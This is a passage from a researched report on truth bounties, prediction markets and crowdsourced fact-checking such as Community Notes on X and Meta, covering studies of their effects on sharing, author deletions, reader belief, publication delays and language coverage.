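A lighter form of stake is voluntary. Marshall Van Alstyne's truth guarantees let speakers back their own claims with money, and the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Michael Gilbert have proposed a similar contract called a "truth bounty". An honest author risks little, so readers can treat the offer as a sign of honesty. An article from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, concedes that readers may believe a false claim more if it carries a guarantee, at least until someone challenges it.

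*Truth warrants* (Nichols, 2025) describes three large experiments at Boston University in which people could take financial responsibility for the accuracy of news they shared. With this option, people shared better-quality news, held more accurate beliefs about it, and paid more attention to true headlines. Some of the effect carried over when they would earn more by sharing false news and had no financial responsibility for its truth.

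These experiments are the best evidence that stakes can change how people handle news, but they used headlines that the researcher could already classify as true or false. They therefore don't address the problem facing Truth Post and SocialTrustr, which is finding someone to settle a claim whose truth nobody has established. Ordinary users would also have to want the option of staking on a platform where most sharing is free.

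### What a market price means

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. A trader who thinks the event is 70% likely will buy at 60 cents, expecting to gain 10 cents per contract, and the purchases push the price up. The price therefore works as a probability. Traders profit when they disagree with the crowd and turn out to be right, so they have a reason to look for information that others have missed.

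*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) cites a result by Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz that, under one standard assumption about how traders treat risk, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by their budgets. If a trader with $9,000 believes the probability is 0.2 and one with $1,000 believes it is 0.9, the price will be 0.27. Budgets therefore weight traders' beliefs much as reputation scores would. Successful traders gain influence as their budgets grow, but anyone can enter with a large budget and no record.

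Election forecasts from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a long-running academic project, were off by an average of 1.33 percentage points on the eve of the vote. More than 100 days ahead, they were significantly more accurate than polls. Elections suit markets well because many people have relevant information, the outcome is public and its date is known in advance. This record is weak evidence of how well markets would work for claims in news articles, which usually concern the past and may never receive an official answer.

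A market could trade on the claim "Average water bills in Millbrook have at least doubled since 2022" if the contract named the tariffs that would decide it. But anybody could then read those tariffs, so few people would want to take the losing side. Trading would be thin, which makes a price easier to manipulate and less informative. *Truth Markets and Their Discontents* (Harper and Bambauer, 2026) adds that small markets offer too little to attract people with valuable evidence. For example, a congressional staff member who knows that their boss takes bribes will not risk a career for $10,000. One participant in the Ethereum discussion recommended that the operator subsidise trading, but also warned that an insultingly small payment might make people do less research than they would for nothing.

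Many news claims aren't precise enough to trade. Harper and Bambauer give the example of the claim that cancer deaths are rising, which is true of the total number but false after adjusting for the population's age. A market could use either measure, but someone would have to choose the wording, and disputes over misleading stories are often about that choice. News reports also change as events develop, so a contract would have to specify which version it covered.

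### Who settles the bet

Traders need somebody to declare the outcome. On Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on a blockchain, each contract states its own rule for deciding the outcome and often names the sources that count. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) reports that somebody proposes the result and puts up a bond, and that the result stands if nobody disputes it within a set period of two hours to two days. People dispute only about 1.5% of proposals. Holders of a token called UMA decide those cases in a secret vote that takes another 48–96 hours, and voters on the wrong side lose some of their tokens.

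Like Truth Post, this system uses a bond, a challenge and a paid jury, but it works at a far larger scale, settling billions of dollars of trading. It has attracted proposers and challengers, which Truth Post did not, presumably because traders already have money at stake in the outcome. Disputes are rare partly because most contracts concern events whose result is obvious, so the low rate is weak evidence of how often people would dispute rulings on contested news stories.

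The UMA system is supposed to be safe because buying enough tokens to control a vote would cost more than an attacker could win. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) warns that a small group could sway the result if it holds many tokens or if few other holders vote, and reports that such problems have already appeared on Polymarket. A large token holder may also have bet on the outcome.

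Sometimes the real outcome doesn't fit the contract. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) describes Polymarket's market on the 2024 World Blitz Championship in chess. Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi were both declared winners, but the market could mark only one of them as true.

An operator's rules can also prevent a market from paying out when the event it names occurs. Kalshi, an American prediction market, offered a contract on whether Ayatollah Ali Khamenei would be out as Iran's supreme leader before 1 March 2026. He was killed before that date, but Kalshi declined to pay out because its policy excludes outcomes caused by a death, and some users sued. Harper and Bambauer explain that the policy is meant to stop anyone from profiting from an assassination. However, because traders were also pricing in this rule, the contract's price did not represent the probability that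 he would lose power.

Markets also rely on the reporting they might be used to judge. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) dated events on Polymarket by the first web report that met each contract's rule, because the official settlement always comes later. A contract about whether a news story is true would need further reporting before anyone could settle it. Until then, its price would be a forecast of what journalists, or the token holders who read them, will eventually say.

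## What a displayed rating changes

The value of a displayed market price, score or note depends on how people respond to it. Readers may believe the claim less or share it less, and the author may delete the post or behave differently afterwards. These effects can occur separately, as when someone still believes a story but doesn't repost it because friends would see the correction under it. The evidence on sharing and on authors comes mainly from Community Notes, where researchers can follow real posts. X's data do not record what readers think, so the evidence on belief comes from survey experiments.

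### Sharing after a note appears

Most posts get few new reposts after the first day or two, so a drop after a note appears is weak evidence that the note caused it. Comparing posts with and without notes is also misleading, because the two groups differ from the start. Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2024), in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*, found a median of 432 reposts in 36 hours for posts with a displayed note, and 258 for posts whose proposed notes stayed hidden. Two teams compared posts with displayed notes to posts with hidden notes, but adjusted for such differences.

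Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues (2025), in *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, tracked 40,078 posts from March to June 2023, of which 6,757 received a displayed note. They compared each of these 6,757 with a synthetic control, a weighted average of posts with hidden notes. The weights were chosen so that the average gained views, likes, replies and reposts at the same pace as the post did before its note appeared. Suppose a post has 1,000 reposts when its note appears, and an equal mix of two other posts, with 800 and 1,200 reposts, matches its history. If those two gain another 100 and 300 reposts, the post would probably have gained 200 without its note. If it gained only 110, the note prevented an estimated 90 reposts, or 45% of the expected 200.

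The averages over the 48 hours after a note appeared were:

| Measure | Change in growth after the note | Change in the post's total |
|---|---|---|
| Reposts | −46.1% | −11.6% |
| Likes | −44.1% | −13.3% |
| Replies | −21.9% | −6.9% |
| Views | −13.5% | −5.5% |

Notes therefore reduced public support for a post much more than they reduced the number of people who saw it. Slaughter and colleagues warn that people who see a false claim can come to believe it later, even if they doubted it at first.

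Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues (2026) used difference-in-differences in *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, the published version of the 2024 study. They started from 237,180 English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024. They paired each post that had a displayed note with a similar post by a similar author where the note stayed hidden, and compared how reposts changed in each pair from the time the note appeared. If reposts fell from 100 an hour to 20 under the noted post, and from 100 to 50 under its partner, the note would have caused a 60% reduction, because the post got 20 reposts where 50 were expected. The actual reduction averaged 61.2% over the first 12 hours, growing from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

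Most of the gap between 46.1% and 61.2% is probably due to the different periods studied. For the months that Slaughter's team studied, Chuai's monthly estimates were between 45.6% and 55.2%. In the 2024 version, the estimated effect was about 25% in the first two months after the launch and 70.5% by the end of the period.

Both methods assume that the posts with hidden notes show what would have happened to the others if their notes had stayed hidden too. This could fail if notes stay hidden because the posts are less clearly wrong, since an obvious falsehood might lose its audience sooner anyway. Slaughter's team reached the same conclusions when they used only comparison posts whose notes had scored highly. When they treated each note as if it had appeared an hour earlier, they found no effect in that hour, as expected. Chuai's estimates also held up when the team allowed the paired posts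 to drift apart for other reasons after the note by twice as much as they ever had before it.

X also ran a randomised test, in which notes made people 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts. The larger drops in the field are compatible with this, because each missing repost also prevents the reposts that would have followed from it. If everyone becomes 30% less likely to repost, reposts by people who saw the original fall by 30%, but reposts of those reposts fall by 51% (1 − 0.7²). Slaughter's team found that noted posts spread through shorter chains of people than synthetic controls that grew by the same amount.

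A displayed note reduced reposts by 68.2% among people who had never interacted with the author and by 58.6% among people who had. The reduction was almost identical for left-leaning and right-leaning users (62.5% and 62.6%), and users who often saw misinformation responded as much as others. Chuai and colleagues attribute the whole effect to users' choices, because X's published recommendation algorithm does not penalise posts for having notes. Some of the effect could still be indirect if the feed shows a post to fewer people once it gets fewer likes.

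The drop in reposts also varied with the note's readability and length. Slaughter's team found that notes a ten-year-old could read were associated with a 47.4% drop in further reposts, compared with 38.8% for notes that needed more than ten years of schooling. Notes of two or three sentences did slightly better than shorter or longer ones. These are correlations, so the easier notes may have dealt with simpler falsehoods.

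### Why the total effect is smaller

A note can't undo reposts that have already happened, so its effect over the whole life of a post is:

total reduction = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come

The average post in Slaughter's study would have had 2,234 reposts without a note, and about 1,670 of them happened before the note appeared. The note prevented 46.1% of the remaining 560 or so, which is 259 reposts, or 11.6% of the total.

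Sorting the posts by how quickly the note appeared shows how much timing matters. The share still to come can be calculated from the other two figures.

| Time from post to note | Reduction after the note | Share of reposts still to come | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–12 hours | 49.6% | 50% | 24.9% |
| 12–23 hours | 44.1% | 28% | 12.3% |
| 23–47 hours | 38.8% | 11% | 4.3% |
| More than 47 hours | 6.2% | 2% | 0.1% |

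For notes that appeared within two days, a longer delay changed the effect on later sharing fairly little. Later notes had a smaller total effect mainly because there was less sharing left to prevent. Very late notes may draw new attention to a post. In the slowest group of notes, views after the note grew 13.6% faster than expected and replies 27% faster, although likes and reposts still fell.

Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced a post's total reposts over its first 36 hours by an average of 14.9%. Half of the noted posts' reposts came in the first 6.25 hours, while the median note took 18.1 hours to appear. The 14.9% figure weights all posts equally, regardless of size. The average number of reposts was 1,792 with notes, against a predicted 2,222 without them, which is a reduction of 19%.

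The team's model predicts that total reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after its post. This is an extrapolation, because only 5.2% of notes appeared within four hours, and none within the first 74 minutes. A note shown after two hours would also reach people before critical replies had accumulated, and nobody knows whether it would work as well.

Chuai's team cites figures from Meta that show the same difference between later and total sharing. Warning labels on false election posts reduced total sharing by about 8%. Meta also said that labelling false posts and showing them to fewer people cut their later sharing by about 80%. Notes on X cut later sharing by 61.2% without any reduction in distribution.

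### What authors do

Researchers can test whether notes make authors delete posts by comparing posts whose notes score just above and just below the 0.40 threshold for publication, a method called a regression discontinuity design. A note that scores 0.41 is about as good as one that scores 0.39, but readers see only the first. If authors delete noticeably more of the posts just above the threshold, publishing the note is the likely cause.

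Chuai and colleagues found that the odds of deletion jumped by 94.3% at the threshold. If authors would otherwise have deleted 10% of the posts, that increase in odds means they deleted about 18%. Account suspensions did not jump in the same way, so the authors were probably removing the posts themselves. *Can Crowdchecking Curb Misinformation?*, a study in *Information Systems Research*, applied the same method to 264,600 posts from mid-2024 and early 2025. Posts with public notes were 32% more likely to disappear than posts whose notes only contributors could see, according to the University of Rochester's *The most effective online fact-checkers?* That would raise the same 10% baseline to about 13%.

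The studies cover different periods, which may explain part of the gap. Both estimates apply to notes near the threshold. The Rochester researchers think people delete their posts to protect their reputations, and verified users were particularly quick to do so.

An author who deletes one post does not necessarily become more careful. In *Community-based fact-checking does not detectably reduce subsequent misleading posting by corrected users*, Chuai, Renault and colleagues (2026) followed 19,854 accounts for four weeks before and after a note appeared on one of their posts, and compared them with accounts whose notes stayed hidden. After a first public note, the number of original posts changed by −0.1% (95% confidence interval −2.7% to +2.6%). The number of posts that a GPT model classified as misleading did not change significantly either. Repeat corrections had no detectable effect on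 how much people posted.

The quarter of accounts that had posted the most misleading material posted 10.2% more after a note than comparable accounts without one. Their misleading posts rose by an estimated 8.3%, but the researchers call this evidence only suggestive. Of the 14 account characteristics they tested, only misleadingness had a significant effect on how accounts responded, and it remained significant after they corrected for the number of tests. The increase may be a defiant reaction to the note. It may also come from the attention a post tends to get around the time its note appears, which could encourage anyone to post more.

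These results matter because the roughly 36% of corrected accounts with more than one noted post received 76% of all corrections. The study counted only original posts, so it can't show whether people changed what they reposted. In an earlier field experiment on the platform, which the study cites, people who were publicly told that they had shared false political news then reposted lower-quality and more partisan material.

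### What readers believe and trust

*Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* (Drolsbach, Solovev and Pröllochs, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,810 Americans saw 36 real posts from X, half of them misleading. One group saw the posts alone. The other groups saw every misleading post with a flag from expert fact-checkers, a flag from community fact-checkers, or a real community note explaining the problem. People rated how misleading each post was and how much they trusted each fact-check. The table converts all ratings to a 0–100 scale, and the last two columns show the change from the group that saw no fact-checks.

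| Display on misleading posts | Trust in the fact-check | Misleading posts seemed more misleading by | Accurate posts seemed less misleading by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert flag | 59 | 7.1 points | 5.2 points |
| Community flag | 57 | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Community note | 63 | 9.6 points | 3.2 points |

People trusted expert flags and flags from ordinary users almost equally, so the advantage of notes seems to come from the explanation rather than from being written by ordinary users. Joe Biden's supporters trusted notes more than Donald Trump's did (68 against 58), but both groups trusted notes more than expert flags. Notes did better than flags mainly on neutral posts and on posts that favoured the reader's own side, which people are more inclined to believe.

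*Trust the crowd*, an experiment with claims about homelessness, found crowdsourced fact-checks as effective as expert ones at reducing confidence in false claims. *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023) summarises earlier research that found the same for labels from fact-checkers, algorithms and other users. It also reports that the effect of labels had faded in the few studies that checked later.

Belief changed by less than ten points in Drolsbach's experiment, while reposts on X fell by about half. These numbers are on different scales and can't be compared directly, but they are what one would expect if some people stop sharing a post without changing their minds about it.

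### Posts without a label

Drolsbach's team measured how well people told misleading posts from accurate ones by averaging the last two columns of the table. By that measure, expert flags (6.1 points) were not significantly worse than notes (6.4), because flags made the unlabelled posts seem more trustworthy. This raised the flags' score because every unlabelled post in the experiment was accurate. On X, most misleading posts have no note and could gain trust in the same way. The comparison therefore favours flags, and notes might have a clearer advantage on a real platform.

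This is the implied truth effect, which Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, derive from Bayes' rule. Suppose a reader initially gives a headline the probability t of being true and thinks that fact-checkers have examined a share c of all headlines. If checkers make no mistakes and label everything they find false, a headline without a label should have the probability:

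t / (t + (1 − t)(1 − c))

Suppose a reader gives a headline a 0.5 probability of being true, and checkers label only the headlines they find false. If the reader thinks checkers examine 5% of headlines, a missing label should raise that probability only to 0.51. A reader who thinks they examine half will raise it to 0.67, even if the true share is 5%. If checkers also label the headlines they find true, a missing label only means that nobody has checked the headline, and the probability stays at 0.5.

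"The Implied Truth Effect" reports two Mechanical Turk experiments on whether tagging some false headlines makes untagged headlines more believable. In the first, 5,271 people rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false headlines, and half of them saw a "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" tag on six of the false ones. The tags modestly reduced belief in those six, but people who saw them rated the untagged headlines as more accurate than people who saw no tags did. In the second, 1,568 people said which headlines they would consider sharing, and the warning was a much more noticeable "FALSE" tag. People who saw these tags were more willing to share untagged headlines than people who saw no tags. When some true headlines also had a "TRUE" tag, this effect reversed slightly.

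Later results are mixed. Drolsbach's team found the effect with all three kinds of fact-check. In an exploratory analysis in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, "false" labels had no significant effect on unlabelled true headlines. In *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?* (2021), a general warning about misinformation, not attached to any headline, made people doubt true news as well. So the effect probably depends on whether people take the labels to mean that somebody is checking everything or that much of the news is unreliable.

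Slaughter and colleagues could not test for implied truth on X. If it occurs there, the comparison posts would gain reposts because they lack a note, which would make notes look slightly more effective at reducing reposts than they are.

### Ratings of outlets

An outlet's rating can appear as soon as an article does, which avoids the delay that limits notes. A rating that reduced sharing by only 15% from the first minute would prevent about as many reposts as the average note on X. Kim, Moravec and Dennis ran two experiments on whether people pay attention to such ratings, reported in *Combating Fake News on Social Media with Source Ratings*. They compared an expert rating, based on fact-checks of the outlet's articles, with two user ratings. One averaged users' ratings of individual articles, and the other came from users rating the outlet directly.

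Expert ratings, averaged article ratings and direct ratings of the outlet all changed how much people believed an article, and people who believed an article were more willing to read, like, comment on and share it. Low ratings had more effect than high ones. When the rating was low, expert ratings and averaged article ratings had more effect than direct ratings of the outlet. This supports Epstein, Pennycook and Rand's suggestion that platforms build outlet scores from ratings of articles. Readers' existing opinions still had a strong influence, and people were more likely to believe and spread articles that matched them.

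People who had seen ratings on some sources became more sceptical of unrated ones, despite instructions not to be. This is the opposite of the implied truth effect, but it agrees with the slight reversal that Pennycook's team saw after adding "TRUE" tags. When people see both good and bad ratings, they seem to treat a missing rating as a bad sign, which would hurt small outlets like the Millbrook paper. The experiments measured what people said they would do, so they don't show how much a rating would reduce sharing on a live platform.

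### Showing doubt instead of a verdict

None of these experiments put a probability beside a news claim. The closest tests compare labels that express different degrees of certainty. According to *Is Explanation the Cure?*, specific labels such as "rated false" reduce belief more than vaguer ones such as "disputed", the wording Facebook adopted after the 2016 election. Pennycook's experiments used both wordings, but one measured belief and the other measured willingness to share, so they can't show which wording works better.

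Drolsbach's team tested whether a verdict adds anything to an explanation. They showed 675 people notes with or without a label saying that community fact-checkers had found the post misleading. The label made misleading posts seem 2.0 points more misleading and accurate posts 1.4 points less misleading. Average trust in the notes stayed the same, but it rose by 2.5 points among Trump supporters and fell by 2.6 among Biden supporters. Community Notes leaves the conclusion to the reader, which makes its notes slightly less persuasive.

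These comparisons favour strong wording because every labelled item was false or misleading, so any extra disbelief counted as an improvement. A real system will sometimes be wrong. If 70% of the claims it flags as doubtful are false, a reader with no other information should give each one a 30% chance of being true. A "false" label that pushed belief close to zero would do harm whenever the claim was true. A calibrated display should move people less when the system is less certain. A fair test would include some wrong labels and measure whether readers' confidence matches how often the claims are true. Drolsbach and colleagues list wrongly labelled posts among the questions for future research.

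The best evidence that people can use a displayed likelihood comes from a study by Guilbeault, Woolley and Becker, in which groups of raters improved more after seeing the group's average likelihood estimate than after seeing the percentage of yes and no votes. But those participants had just estimated a likelihood themselves and were about to do so again. Someone scrolling through a feed may take "30% likely to be true" to mean "false", or may not notice it at all.

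## Coverage, speed and the supply of raters

A note can change what people share or believe only if they see it, and X publishes few of the notes that contributors write. Selvam and colleagues counted 1.85 million notes on X from the programme's start in January 2021 to January 2025. About 145,000 (7.9%) had the status Helpful, 73,300 (4.0%) were Not Helpful, and 1.63 million (88.1%) still needed more ratings. Contributors had submitted 126.9 million ratings, about 69 per note, and 59.7% of the ratings were "helpful".

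The 7.9% somewhat understates the share of corrections that X displays, because the total includes notes saying that a post needs no correction, which X never displays. *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025), by Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, describes such notes as a debate among contributors.

The newest figure, from *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026), is slightly higher. X published 91,670 (10.7%) of 857,256 notes written between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026. One likely reason is the Gaussian scorer, a second scoring model that X introduced in November 2025 to publish notes with fewer ratings. The shares may also differ because Selvam's covers notes that had Helpful status on one date, while Laprevotte's may include some that X later withdrew.

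### How long publication takes

The median delay between a post and its published note was 18.1 hours in Chuai's data. Estimates of the average delay are longer. *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (March 2026), an opinion from the Oversight Board, which Meta funds to review its moderation decisions, cites two studies of X with averages of 26 and 65.7 hours. According to Fortune (2025), the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas put the average at 14 days in 2025, down from more than 100 days in 2022.

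A few very late notes can produce most of this spread. If 95 notes appear after 18 hours and five after nine months, the median is 18 hours and the average is about 14 days. *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), which reported the 65.7-hour average, also drew on notes whose final status was either Helpful or Not Helpful, so its average may include notes that readers never saw. The median better reflects how long a typical published note takes to appear.

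*Beyond the Crowd* (2025) divides the delay into two parts for about 30,000 notes on health posts. The median time from a post to its first note was 10.4 hours, and the rating stage added 7.2 hours. The sum, 17.6 hours, is close to Chuai's median. More than half of the delay passes before there is a note to rate, so a better scoring rule can shorten only the rating stage.

### Notes with too few ratings

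The scoring formula makes it hard for a note with few ratings to reach the publication threshold of 0.40. Laprevotte shows that the penalty on note intercepts works roughly like this:

note intercept = average surplus × k / (k + 8.97)

Here k is the number of ratings, and the average surplus is how far the ratings exceed, on average, what the raters' generosity and viewpoints would predict. This is equivalent to giving every note about nine imaginary ratings with a surplus of zero. The 8.97 is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, about 60.

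In the Millbrook example, the note about water tariffs had a surplus of 0.70 because raters on both sides approved of it. With five ratings, its intercept would be only 0.25. The less enthusiastic the raters, the more of them a note needs:

| Average surplus | Ratings needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 or less | no number is enough |

The penalty guards against notes passing on a few lucky or friendly ratings, but it also holds back notes that would pass with more ratings. Laprevotte rebuilt X's main model and found 529,847 unpublished notes that met its other main conditions and missed only the 0.40 threshold. Of these, 178,783 (33.7%) had an average surplus above 0.40, so they would eventually cross the threshold if they kept getting similar ratings.

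Most of them will not get those ratings. Laprevotte looked at the 152,749 such notes that were at least 180 days old. After the first day, 44.3% received no further ratings from established raters, and after three days 68.8% received none. People mostly rate notes on posts that appear in their feeds, and posts soon stop appearing there.

Raters are also becoming scarcer relative to notes. According to *Community Notes Across Platforms* (2026), submitted notes rose 59% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while ratings per note fell 35%, which implies that total ratings grew by only about 3%. AI programs, which X has allowed to write notes since July 2025, add notes that need rating without adding human raters.

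The supply of human writers is small too. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, found that 30,000 to 40,000 people a month wrote at least one note in 2024, and that the number mostly fell in 2025. In 2024 the top 1% of writers wrote almost a third of all helpful notes. According to Laprevotte, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues found that people whose first note became Helpful were far more likely to write another. Low publication rates may therefore drive writers away, though people who write a good first note may also have been keener from the start.

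### Notes that opponents reject

Other notes have plenty of ratings but stay hidden because one side objects. In June 2026, posts on X claimed that Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, had received none of 24,000 newly counted votes. The Associated Press's automated feed had updated the totals for one group of candidates a minute before the group that included Pratt, and somebody took a screenshot in between. Pratt received 21,870 votes across the two updates, more than either of his main rivals.

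*Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* (DiResta, 2026) found 60 notes on 29 of these posts, which had about 25 million views in total. Fifty-one notes refuted the claim, citing sources such as the county's official results, and eight defended it. By 10 June, none of the 60 had Helpful status. A tool that separates deadlocked notes from those with too few ratings classed nearly all of them as deadlocked.

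DiResta concludes that a political faction with a motive to believe a claim can veto its correction. That is the most natural reading, since the evidence was public and even the Trump administration's prosecutor in Los Angeles had called the claim false. But the posts had about two notes each, so some raters may have rejected one note because they thought another was better. The data also date from about a week after the rumour began, when the notes' status could still change.

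More ratings would not have helped much here. Of the notes in Laprevotte's analysis that missed only the threshold, about two thirds had an average surplus below 0.40. These low-scoring notes include poor ones as well as accurate but contested ones, like those about Pratt.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes publishing a note once its ratings are stronger than those of notes X has published before. The rule would add to the notes X publishes now without removing any. It has been tested only on past data.

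The rule summarises a note's ratings with four numbers for each side of the viewpoint line:

- total support, which adds up how far favourable ratings exceed each rater's usual rating, with a cap on any one person's contribution
- total opposition, measured in the same way
- the number of raters
- the number of raters far from the middle of the line

A new note beats an old one if it has at least as much support, at least as many raters and at least as many far-out raters on both sides, and no more opposition on either side. A note with twice the support of an old one but slightly more opposition from one side does not beat it. The rule publishes a note if it meets four conditions:

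1. It beats at least five notes that X has published.
2. No note that X has rated Not Helpful beats it.
3. Its total support is at least 3.0, the equivalent of about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass after one more objection of the maximum strength from either side.

The rule adds up support instead of averaging it, so a favourable rating can never count against a note. Under X's formula, a favourable rating can move a note further from publication. If a generous rater, whose usual rating is 0.7, calls a note helpful, the note's total surplus rises by 0.3, but each extra rating raises the total it needs by 0.40.

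Laprevotte used notes written before 10 November 2025 as precedents and replayed the 857,256 later notes in order. The rule would have published 105,019 of them, including 75.4% of those that X published and 35,945 that X did not. Adding those 35,945 to the notes X published would raise the total by 39.2%. Only 31 of them later became Not Helpful on X.

Laprevotte judged quality using ratings that X collects by occasionally showing contributors notes at random, which avoids the bias of people choosing what to rate. For the added notes, 85.8% of these ratings were favourable, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X published and 92.0% for notes that X and the rule both published. By this measure, the added notes are about as good as X's more marginal choices and worse than its typical ones. If the rule waited until a note's status locked after two weeks, it would add 22,351 notes with 91.0%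 favourable ratings, about the same as X's overall 90.8%, but they would appear too late to affect most sharing. These figures measure whether contributors found the notes helpful, and nobody checked whether the added notes were true.

On notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours, after allowing for X's processing time and its temporary hold on new notes. That gain matters little because the first note usually takes ten hours to arrive. The average lead was 9.3 hours because X takes very long to publish some notes.

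Lowering X's threshold until it added a similar number of notes gave slightly worse results, with 83.8% favourable ratings. Loosening the Gaussian scorer was a stronger alternative. At the two-week lock, the notes that only the loosened scorer added scored 2.1 points higher than those that only the precedent rule added, although few of the latter had enough random ratings to be scored. X might therefore get much of the benefit by loosening a model it already runs.

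The rule also changes who can manipulate the system. In simulations, one established account could remove 5.6% of the published notes it targeted, down from 24.4% under X's main model, but five coordinated accounts could get 17.7% of unpublished notes published, up from 4.0%. A stricter version lowers the latter share to 11.9%, but also cuts the added notes to 19,927 and the median lead to ten minutes. The rule would not help much in cases like the Pratt rumour, because it limits how much opposition a note can have from either side.

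### What outside audits found

Several groups have collected posts they considered false and counted how many had a note. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes 'failed' to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates the credibility of news sites, did this for claims about the 2026 US midterm elections. Fortune (2024) described an earlier audit by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a group that tracks online speech. In Indicator's *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) examined posts that the American bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025.

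| Audit | Posts examined | Share with a displayed note |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024 | 283 misleading election posts on X with an accurate proposed note | 26% |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | X posts with false claims about the midterms | 6.9% |
| Mantzarlis, September 2026 | X posts fact-checked by AFP | 20.5% |
| Mantzarlis, September 2026 | Instagram posts fact-checked by AFP | 3.0% |

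The different samples explain some of the gap between 26% and 6.9%. Every post in the 2024 audit already had an accurate note awaiting approval, while NewsGuard also counted posts for which nobody may have written one. NewsGuard found notes on 13 posts, so its sample must have been just under 190. It also reported that four false election claims by Elon Musk, who owns X, had no notes.

These audits give good evidence that notes often fail to appear on false claims that professionals consider important. They can't show what share of all falsehoods on a platform gets a note, because the auditors chose the posts. The auditors may have chosen unusually difficult ones, since election rumours divide raters more than scams do. The audits also don't count views, though one note on a post with ten million views may matter more than notes on a hundred obscure copies.

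NewsGuard's 6.9% is also not directly comparable with the 47% of 2022 midterm rumours for which Wack, Duskin and Hodel found a professional fact-check. They counted a rumour as covered if one article about it existed, even though people who saw the rumour in a post may never have seen the article, whereas NewsGuard looked for a correction on each post.

Wack and Warren studied posts that users had asked Grok to check, rather than posts chosen by professionals. Contributors proposed notes on about a fifth of the posts about politics, crime or health, and on about one in nine of those about sports or the economy. The share with a displayed note ranged from 1.9% for sports to 5.1% for technology. Many of the posts were accurate and needed no note. In every topic, inaccurate posts received displayed notes more often than accurate ones.

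Meta gave Indicator two responses to the 3.0% figure. It said that its system is newer than X's and needs time, and that it labels twice as many posts a day with notes as it did under its American fact-checking programme. The first is reasonable, as X had been running its system since 2021. The second depends on what Meta counts. Mündges (2026) notes in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* that Meta reported 49.34 million pieces of content with fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025, or about 135,000 a day. Meta's Community Notes publishes about 240 notes a day. If fact-checking in the United States was on a similar scale to Europe's, Meta's comparison must leave out most of the posts that carried a label.

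The European total is so high because software applied each verdict to other posts making the same claim. A note applies to only one post, so someone has to write a new note for each copy and raters have to approve it. *Community Notes Across Platforms* explores reusing notes by matching those on X to posts that make the same claim on Bluesky, another social network. Such matching could increase both the value of each note and the damage from a wrong one.

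For *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (2026), Mantzarlis also collected 6,519 notes that Meta published on Facebook, Instagram and Threads in the month before the midterms. An AI model classified 1,669 of them (26%) as being about American politics. Mantzarlis checked 5% of the classifications and agreed with 90% of those he checked. Some notes corrected politicians, whom Meta had not allowed its fact-checkers to flag. Many others added unnecessary context or opinion instead of checking a fact.

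This collection includes only published notes, so it can't show how many false election posts received no note. The Oversight Board had understood that Meta would release data comparable to X's, including ratings and the full text of notes. By November 2026 Meta was publishing only a page with about 40 notes from the previous day. Mantzarlis obtained the rest from a data feed behind that page.

### Coverage across languages

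Stalled notes are a bigger problem where fewer people take part. Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025), in *Crowd Participation and Dependence on Professional Fact-Checking Across Languages*, sorted 671,358 notes written on X between September 2024 and June 2025 by language. The notes were in 79 languages, but more than 90% were in English, Spanish, Japanese, Portuguese or French. The table shows how often notes in some of the larger languages became Helpful, overall and when they cited a certified fact-checking organisation.

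| Language | Notes | Rated Helpful | Rated Helpful if citing a fact-checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 413,950 | 7.8% | 13.8% |
| Spanish | 62,753 | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Japanese | 58,776 | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Turkish | 14,621 | 16.5% | 26.0% |
| Polish | 5,523 | 5.8% | 5.6% |
| Italian | 3,224 | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Serbian | 1,818 | 24.3% | 30.2% |

Serbian's high rate may reflect X's separate scoring models for newer regions and for languages other than English, rather than better notes. These models make it easier for a note to pass when there are few raters. They seem not to work for languages with fewer than about 100 notes. Of the 48 such languages, 42 had no Helpful notes.

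India is among the countries with the most posts on X, but the dataset contains fewer than 700 notes in Indian languages, 391 of them in Hindi. X admitted Indian contributors only in April 2024, and many probably write in English. Stewart and colleagues had no data on posts, so they could not tell whether a language with few notes had little misinformation or too few volunteers. They also relied on software to infer the language of short texts, and its figures for the rarest languages are unreliable.

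### Notes and professional fact-checks

Only 3.2% of the notes in Stewart's data linked to a certified fact-checking organisation. X rated 12.7% of these Helpful, compared with 8.1% of the others, so about one published note in 20 cites a fact-checker. The citation may persuade raters, but the difference could also arise because fact-checkers prefer claims they can settle.

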